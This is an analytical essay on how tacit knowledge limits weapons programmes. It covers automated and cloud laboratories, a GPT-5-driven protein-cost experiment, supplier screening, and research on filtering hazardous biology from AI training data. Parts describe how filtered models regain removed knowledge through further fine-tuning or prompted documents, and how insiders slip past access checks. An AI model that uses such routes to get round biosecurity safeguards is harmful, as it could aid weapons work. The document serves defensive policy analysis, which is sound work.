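Factories had been through a similar change decades earlier. A machinist cuts metal parts on a lathe or milling machine, and a good one can tell from the sound and feel of the cut when something is going wrong. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to automate the work. In record-playback, a machinist made one part while the machine recorded the movements so it could repeat them. In numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements from a drawing and put them on a punched tape, so no machinist had to make the part first.

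The historian David Noble compared record-playback with numerical control in *Forces of Production* (1984). Record-playback captured a machinist's skill without anyone having to describe it, but manufacturers still needed machinists to make the recordings. Noble argued that managers and the American military preferred numerical control partly because it moved control of the work from the shop floor to the office. Numerical control also had a technical advantage for aircraft makers. They wanted complicated shapes that even an excellent machinist could hardly cut by hand, so there would have been no good performance to record.

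Noble found that factories using numerical control still needed experienced operators to notice problems and step in before the machine ruined an expensive part. Tools wear, some pieces of metal are harder than others, and programmers make mistakes. The skill of guiding the cutter by hand had largely gone and programmers had taken over the planning, but operators had the new job of supervising a machine that could go wrong very quickly.

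Operators who have cut metal by hand know what a bad cut sounds like, but their successors may have only watched the machine. The successors can presumably learn some of the same signs by watching, though they will have fewer chances to experiment. The American weapons laboratories have a similar difficulty now that new designers learn from simulations and teachers who remember the nuclear tests.

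### Can a printer replace a workshop?

A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers from a digital file, and some printers work in metal. Since about 2015 specialists have argued over whether 3D printing will help more countries get nuclear weapons. In *3-D Printing the Bomb?* (2015), the political scientists Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe warned that it could make weapons programmes easier to carry out and harder to detect. A country might receive a file electronically and print a part that it would otherwise have to import or have skilled machinists make. In 2017 Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer and former international inspector, was much more sceptical that printing offered such a country any real advantage.

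The worry is reasonable when it comes to shape, because a file specifies a part's shape exactly and anyone can copy the file. But a printed part can have the right shape and still be weak inside. Manufacturers who print metal parts for aircraft have to learn which settings produce sound parts and how to find hidden flaws, and they learn this largely by making and testing many parts. A file can include the settings that worked on one machine, but they may not work on another. Soviet and American biological weapons programmes had the same difficulty when they moved production between sites.

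Printing might still help a country that already has good engineers, by letting them try more versions of a part in less time. They would still have to learn by practice, but they would learn faster. The country wouldn't get its first bomb sooner if it was waiting for fissile material, unless printing sped up production of that too. Kroenig and Volpe's point about detection may therefore matter more, since a country that prints its own parts places fewer orders that others could notice.

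### Laboratories for hire

Customers of a cloud laboratory don't even have to own or operate a machine. They specify an experiment through a website, and robots and automated instruments carry it out. A reporter for The Guardian toured one such laboratory, run by the company Emerald, through the camera of a remote-controlled robot. More than 100 instruments were working around the clock in 1,400 square metres. There were no scientists on the floor, only a few staff who loaded samples and chemicals by following instructions on screens.

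Cloud laboratories are still rare in biology, as the title of *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* indicates, but they are becoming cheaper to use. On 2 March 2026 the American company Ginkgo Bioworks opened one to researchers anywhere, with prices starting at $39 a run, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The US Department of Energy is also paying Ginkgo to build a laboratory with 97 robots in Washington State, which it expects to be running by 2030.

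The customer of a cloud laboratory still has to decide what to ask for, and a language model could help with that. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report the best-documented attempt to combine a language model with a cloud laboratory. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston and asked it to find a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. This technique mixes DNA and many other ingredients with a cell extract that contains the cells' protein-making machinery. The test protein glows green, so a machine can easily measure how much a mixture has produced.

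In each round, GPT-5 proposed a batch of mixtures, and software checked that the robots could make them. The robots then made the mixtures and measured the glow, and GPT-5 used the results to propose the next batch. It designed the first round without seeing any examples, and some of those mixtures produced protein. Over six rounds the laboratory ran 480 plates, each with 384 wells. The whole project took six months, used more than 580 plates and tested about 36,000 mixtures.

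People still did a good deal of the work.

| Work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing mixtures, interpreting results, suggesting new ingredients | GPT-5 |
| Measuring out liquids, incubating, measuring the glow | Robots |
| Writing the instructions that ran the robots | Ginkgo staff |
| Preparing, loading and unloading materials | Ginkgo staff |
| Improving the cell extract and the DNA | Ginkgo staff |
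| Retesting the best mixtures in small tubes | Ginkgo staff, by hand |

In the first round, identical mixtures gave very different results. GPT-5 detected this from the numbers and commented on it in its notes, but staff had to test the liquids by hand to find out how they were behaving. They then changed some of the liquids so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell from over 40 per cent to 17 per cent.

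Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two of GPT-5's 480 plates. In one of them, the ingredients added up to more than a well was supposed to hold. This seems to be the episode an OpenAI researcher described to Scientific American, in which GPT-5 set the amount of water below zero and technicians ran the experiment anyway, with a slightly larger volume.

### How much did the system improve?

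The best mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published result, a saving of 40 per cent. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields:

cost per gram = cost per litre / yield

In the earlier result, a litre cost $1,676 and yielded 2.4 grams, so a gram cost about $698. The new mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre, which implies that a litre cost about $1,283. If only the cost per litre had fallen, a gram would have cost about $535, and if only the yield had risen, about $551. The cheaper mixture and the higher yield therefore contributed about equally to the lower cost per gram.

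Most of the saving per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA, which make up more than 90 per cent of the cost of the earlier mixture. Smith and colleagues normally used the same amounts of both in every reaction, so GPT-5 apparently didn't choose those amounts. By their figures, the ingredients that GPT-5 could vary account for only about $65 of the $393 saved on each litre. But its recipes may have kept the yield high with less extract.

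The higher yield is also hard to attribute to one cause. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when staff had just improved the extract and the DNA, and GPT-5 received more detailed data, internet access and the paper describing the previous record. GPT-5 had suggested some of the ingredients in that paper before seeing it, which is good evidence that its suggestions were useful. But nobody ran the same search with human experts or a simpler program choosing the mixtures, so the language model's own contribution remains unknown.

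The comparison has two further weaknesses. Smith and colleagues took the earlier figure from the published paper and did not repeat that experiment alongside their own. Their 40 per cent comes from the tubes that staff tested by hand, where mixtures yield much more than in the robots' plates. When they used one of the best recipes to make twelve other proteins, only six showed up in a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one system, and that the laboratory work still needed experienced operators.

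Even so, the project involved measuring out 36,000 mixtures, which would have been very hard to do by hand, even for a skilled technician. The robots took over the repetitive handwork, but Ginkgo's staff now had the skill of getting reliable results from them. A customer can benefit from that skill without acquiring it, as long as Ginkgo is willing to do the work.

Other systems are taking over more of the staff's jobs. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, which combines language models and cameras with a two-armed robot. It writes its own procedures, detects mistakes and grows cells about as successfully as people do by hand. In another study, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions that correctly directed a laboratory robot in three experiments, a job Ginkgo's staff had chosen to do themselves so that GPT-5 could concentrate on the biology. These examples suggest that people will have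 fewer tasks left to do, though a demonstration in a prepared laboratory doesn't show that a system can cope with whatever goes wrong in an ordinary one.

### Suppliers as gatekeepers

Automation changes who can prevent misuse. When a technique depends on rare skill, governments can watch the people who have it or pay them to do something else, as the United States did with former Soviet weapons scientists. When the skill is built into a machine or a service, the supplier can decide whom to serve. Someone planning a biological weapon might no longer need to recruit a colleague for a particular step, but would have to deceive a company that keeps records.

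Chan and colleagues regard companies that make DNA to order as a critical control point, because these companies turn a digital design into a physical substance. They recommend that the companies verify customers' identities and check what they order. They rank automated laboratories among the highest-risk uses of AI in biology because, they argue, the danger grows as the system does more by itself. They want a person to authorise any step that could be dangerous and the laboratory to log everything.

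Iraq's purchases show the limits of relying on suppliers. Companies in seven industrial countries sold Iraq equipment, although governments stopped some of the orders. Some of those companies may not have known what the equipment was for, since much of it also has ordinary uses. A company that loses money by refusing an order also has a reason not to ask. A cloud laboratory can see more of what a customer is doing than an equipment supplier can, because it carries out the experiment itself. But one harmless-looking experiment may reveal little about the purpose of the whole project.

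Suppliers' checks also vary in quality. Chan and colleagues report that existing checks missed some AI-designed proteins of concern, and that detection improved substantially after researchers responsibly disclosed the problem and the checks were revised. The checks will need further revision as design tools improve. Verifying customers doesn't require suppliers to recognise every dangerous order, but it does little to stop an insider whose employer is a legitimate customer.

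Cloud laboratories also make export controls hard to apply, according to SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm. Governments designed many of these controls for goods that cross a border, but a customer abroad can use a cloud laboratory while the equipment stays where it is. A customer refused by laboratories in a country with strict screening may also try one in another country. Because there are few cloud laboratories, it is easier to agree on shared rules now than it will be if the laboratories become common.

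Control through suppliers works best when the supplier sells a service and keeps the machine. Once a laboratory owns the machine, the manufacturer may never learn what it is used for. Chan and colleagues therefore want manufacturers of DNA synthesizers to build tamper-resistant screening into the machines. A state with good engineers could build its own machines without screening, as it could once have trained its own technicians. A small group probably couldn't, so screening is likely to be more useful against people who depend most on buying skill they lack.

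## What follows for filtering training data

A supplier can refuse to sell a machine that has a skill built into it, but an AI developer can act earlier by filtering training data so that a model never learns about a hazardous subject. The history of tacit knowledge seems to support opposite conclusions about whether filtering is worth doing.

One possible conclusion is that filtering training data would do little to prevent weapons development. If the decisive knowledge is tacit, it was never in the documents, so a filter can't remove it. Iraq's weapons scientists searched the published literature thoroughly and still had no bomb, so on this view, keeping a model from reading the same literature would hardly have mattered.

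The other view is that scarce skill is a reason to filter, because people learn a skill faster with good written help, especially help that answers their own questions. Removing that help from models keeps the skill hard to acquire.

### What each conclusion assumes

The case against filtering requires not only that tacit knowledge matters, but also that explicit knowledge is unnecessary or so easy to get elsewhere that a model adds nothing. Explicit knowledge is necessary. Even the British veterans of Los Alamos, who had plenty of experience, had to repeat experiments whose results they had left behind. It is more plausible that people can get the documents elsewhere, but that argument doesn't depend on tacit knowledge, since it would be just as strong if people could write every skill down.

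The argument also assumes that text can't convey tacit knowledge. That may be true of the feel of a pipette, but a model can piece together some relational knowledge from documents that never state it. A filter that removed the hundred imaginary letters from laser builders would have removed the evidence about the capacitor.

The case for filtering assumes that written help speeds up learning and that models are an important source of it. The laboratory trial with novices only weakly supports these assumptions. Any benefit from the models was modest and uncertain, and participants found YouTube, which filtering a model's training data would not change, more helpful.

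Both arguments also assume that everyone faces the same obstacle, which a small calculation shows to be a mistake.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that success depends on written knowledge (*W*), bodily skill (*B*) and organisation (*O*), each scored from 0 to 1. The three might multiply:

*S* = *W* × *B* × *O*

Or the weakest might set the limit:

*S* = min(*W*, *B*, *O*)

The table applies both formulas to a beginner with a helpful AI model and to a trained biologist new to a particular subject.

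| Case | *W* | *B* | *O* | Product | Weakest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Beginner, half the written knowledge | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Beginner, half the written knowledge and slower practice | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Biologist | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Biologist, half the written knowledge | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

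Halving the beginner's written knowledge halves her score if the factors multiply, but changes nothing if the weakest factor sets the limit, because her hands-on skill is already the weakest. In the second case, her score would fall only if her written knowledge dropped below 0.2, a quarter of what she started with.

There is a case for filtering when written help also speeds up her learning. If her skill reaches only 0.15 without that help, her score falls by a quarter even under the weakest-factor formula.

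The biologist's weakest factor is written knowledge, so halving it halves her score under either formula. Filtering might therefore hinder trained people more than beginners. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that AI helps trained people more, since people with university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. But these people are also the best able to find and understand the papers without a model.

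Halving probably overstates the filter's effect, because a filter removes only what the model adds to other sources. If the beginner could reach 0.7 by searching the web, a perfect filter would lower her written knowledge from 0.8 to 0.7. Her score would fall from 0.08 to 0.07 if the factors multiply, and would not change if the lowest factor sets the score.

### Which formula fits the history

Libya fits the weakest-factor formula best, because its programme was too badly organised for its money, equipment and weapon designs to help much. Pakistan may be another example, if China's gift of a tested design did little to speed up Pakistan's programme.

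The product of the factors describes the Soviet project better than the weakest factor alone. The project's worst difficulties were in engineering and production, yet the stolen papers still saved it a little effort. If only the weakest factor had counted, better information about the design would have saved none.

Both formulas are compatible with Hymans's finding that badly run projects gain much less from foreign help than well-run ones. Under the product, doubling written knowledge doubles every project's score, which adds less to a badly run project because its score starts lower. Under the other formula, a badly run project gains nothing if organisation is its weakest factor.

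Trials of AI models also give some support to the view that the weakest factor limits success. Models helped novices much more with written biology problems, where physical skill didn't matter, than with laboratory work. But the laboratory result was too uncertain to rule out the alternative view, that the factors multiply.

The weakest-factor formula seems to better describe programmes with one glaring deficiency, while the product formula seems to better describe competent programmes with more even strengths. Most of these cases show what happened when somebody gained documents, whereas filtering takes them away. The nearest historical equivalent to filtering is the British loss of the Los Alamos results, which made extra work for a skilled team but didn't stop it. A small group with little skill or money might not recover so easily.

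### What filtering has achieved

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public experiment on filtering. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, identical except for their data and safeguards. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A program searched every document for terms on a keyword list. The strong filter discarded every document containing two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a gentler version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

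O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on subjects close to biological weapons, whose questions are meant to be harmless in themselves. Models trained on the filtered data scored at about chance on a version that hid the alternative answers, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted further training meant to restore the knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), much longer than safeguards added after training had lasted.

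That resistance is strong compared with the alternatives but modest in absolute terms, since each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble getting good text to train on, because the relatively harmless dataset they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make. If so, the attacker would need the experts or writings that the model was supposed to replace.

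Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier, a program that scores how harmful each document is, to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model they describe only as medium-sized then scored 30.8 per cent on hazardous questions, compared with 33.7 per cent for its unfiltered twin. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the twin's advantage over guessing:

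(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The unfiltered model had little knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in other abilities at the threshold they chose.

OpenAI has filtered the training data of a much larger model, with 116.8 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. OpenAI then tried to make the model dangerous by training it further, but the company's safety advisers concluded that it still fell short of the level that OpenAI calls High. There is no unfiltered version to compare it with, so nobody can say how much of this result was due to the filter. O'Brien and colleagues complain that the leading developers who mention filtering, including OpenAI, have not explained precisely what they removed or how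 they checked the result. Stella Biderman, a member of their team, says the companies "are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing computing power about thirtyfold. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. They lost a little ability in biology and no measurable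 ability in subjects further from medicine.

*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, by researchers from Anthropic and the company AE Studio, describes keeping the knowledge but storing it separately. The researchers gave each of four sensitive subjects its own module, an extra group of artificial neurons, and let only that module learn from text on the subject. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and did not degrade general performance. They measured only how well the models predicted text.

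| Work | Largest model (parameters) | Removed | Effect on target knowledge | Effect on other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 8.42% of documents in the main stage | About chance on the harder test | No loss seen |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Documents scored as harmful | 33.7% to 30.8% | No significant drop |
| OpenAI | 116.8 billion | Harmful content, especially biosecurity | No comparison | No comparison |
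| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical tokens | Around chance on two exams | Slight loss in biology |
| Anthropic | 5 billion | A module for each subject | Similar to filtering | No degradation |

Nobody in these experiments did any laboratory work with a filtered model. OpenAI came closest, with written questions about troubleshooting. O'Brien and colleagues describe their multiple-choice test as covering tacit as well as technical knowledge, but like other written tests it can include only what experts can state. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full version, so the researchers dropped every question that other models could answer from the choices alone. The experiments show that developers can keep a model from learning facts, but they give no direct evidence on whether this makes anyone less capable in a laboratory.

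Giving a filtered model documents during use also undoes part of the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant passage.

### What a filter can and cannot reach

A filter can't directly remove knowledge that nobody wrote down. It can remove texts from which a model might infer that knowledge, but only if someone recognises them as relevant. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier identifies text *about* a subject, whereas some text improves a model's ability in a subject without being about it. A filter could therefore miss the letter that mentions where the capacitor stood if most of the letter is about the builder's holiday.

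Models that learn more from less text make this problem worse. Suppose a filter catches 95 of the 100 letters. A model that needs 20 letters to learn the pattern can't learn it from the 5 that remain, but a model that needs only 4 can. To prevent that, the filter would have to catch at least 97. Something like this happened with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Rathi and Radford recall that it picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

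Recorded troubleshooting, such as threads in which people explain why an experiment failed, is easy to find and remove. But the same advice about contamination or a badly used pipette helps students, vaccine researchers and people with harmful purposes. A filter aimed at hazardous subjects will miss most of this advice, and one broad enough to remove it would make the model bad at ordinary biology. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering hurt performance most in chemistry and biology.

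A better learner would also need fewer examples to apply general advice to an unfamiliar case. Removing only the specialised discussions would then achieve less, so the developer would have to remove more ordinary science to get the same protection. Anthropic acknowledges that some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, including filtering and removable modules.

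Collective knowledge is even harder to filter. A field's sense of which results to trust is spread across everything its members write, so no particular set of documents holds it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a related reason why filtering works for scientific facts but not for toxic language. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If a scientist's judgement is more like a tendency than a fact, filtering will work best on the most explicit knowledge and worst on judgement. A model that can learn from less text would presumably pick up a field's standards from whatever the filter left.

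Text doesn't contain bodily skill, so filtering can't remove it, and a model won't gain a sense of touch by learning more from each document. Text can still tell a learner what to practise, so removing that text may slow her down a little. These conclusions would change if developers trained models on films of laboratory work or measurements of experts' hands, which developers could also filter. O'Brien and colleagues tested only models trained on text.

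So far, filtering has not become less effective as models get larger. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, and the modules showed the same pattern. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so a very large filtered model could have more medical knowledge than a small unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend might reverse if sufficiently capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

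The effectiveness of filtering therefore depends heavily on how well developers can label what to remove. Rathi and Radford's best classifier still disagreed with their reference labels on about 11 per cent of tokens, and when they added more errors, filtering became much less effective. Chen and colleagues found that the classifier that did best on artificial test documents made their filter worse when they added it as a second check, perhaps because real web pages differ from the artificial ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) treats the shortage of good labels as the critical difficulty. It favours storing hazardous knowledge in one removable part of the network, and cites a study in which such a method still worked when only half of the harmful samples had been found.

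### Restricting data by hazard

Filtering training data withholds the removed information from all of a model's users, including people who develop vaccines. Several proposals from 2026 would instead make access depend on how hazardous the information is and who wants it.

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, propose sorting biological data into Biosecurity Data Levels. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* describes five levels. A type of data belongs to a higher level the more likely it is to contribute to a worrying ability in AI models trained on it. Each level has its own technical restrictions, and newly created data has separate rules.

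These proposals mainly concern models that learn from biological data such as genetic sequences, not from prose. Sequences are explicit knowledge rather than tacit, so a restriction can cover them completely. Someone with laboratory skill still has to make what a model trained on them designs. Restricting such data would therefore limit what a skilled group could attempt but would do little to keep beginners from acquiring skill.

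Leaving data out of one model isn't enough if outsiders can add it later. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers then trained it further on data from 110 such viruses and recovered a modest version of an ability that the exclusion was meant to prevent. They could do this because the model and the data were both available, which is an argument for controlling the data.

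Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, wants tiered access to the very large datasets that scientists will create in the coming years. She says it is still unresolved whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a broader range. A narrow rule may miss data from which a model can infer what was withheld, and a broad one would burden many more biologists.

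Rating each dataset separately can also miss risks. EBRC (2026), in a memo on American government data, warns that combining records that are each low-risk could let someone reconstruct characteristics of a pathogen. The laser letters are similar, since no single letter reveals anything. EBRC proposes building managed access into the combined system, which it thinks would make it safer for the government to open up more data.

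Another objection is that restrictions could lead to deaths in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) makes this objection to the levels that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed, although its author admires the proposal. In a new outbreak, vaccine makers may most urgently need the data that look most dangerous. A scheme could include a rule for rapid release, but officials would have to decide to use it before they knew much about the disease.

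NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes applying the tiers to finished tools, with checks on who the users are and whether their purpose is legitimate. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes this as complementary to controls on data. Controlling tools lets providers monitor how people use them, but many tools can no longer be controlled. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5 per cent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

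*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether language models refuse hazardous biological requests, also proposes combining filtering with tiered access. Developers would remove one class of content from pretraining data and have models refuse requests for it from everyone except researchers checking that the filter worked. Only verified scientists with institutional oversight could access a second class, and everyone could access the rest. *BioTIER* acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically deployed the necessary identity checks for this purpose.

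Developers could build such a system in several ways. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. They found that a developer could restore the removed knowledge with fairly little compute compared with retraining from scratch. Another option is to use removable modules. A single training run on four subjects then gives 16 versions, since each subject can be on or off. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model consult a restricted library only when working for a trusted user.

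These arrangements do little to stop a trusted user who means harm. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can get around verification and monitoring, and an insider is also likely to have the hands-on skill that a beginner lacks. Such an insider resembles the biologist in the invented example, for whom written knowledge was the weakest factor. Restricting that knowledge would hinder her only until someone approved her application.

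Tiers would also change how legitimate scientists learn. They would get restricted data much as the laser builders got relational knowledge, by being known to and trusted by people who already had it. This would make skills harder to pass on, as secrecy does at the American weapons laboratories. A narrow top tier would limit the problem to a small number of biologists, but it would leave more of the surrounding science for a model to learn from.
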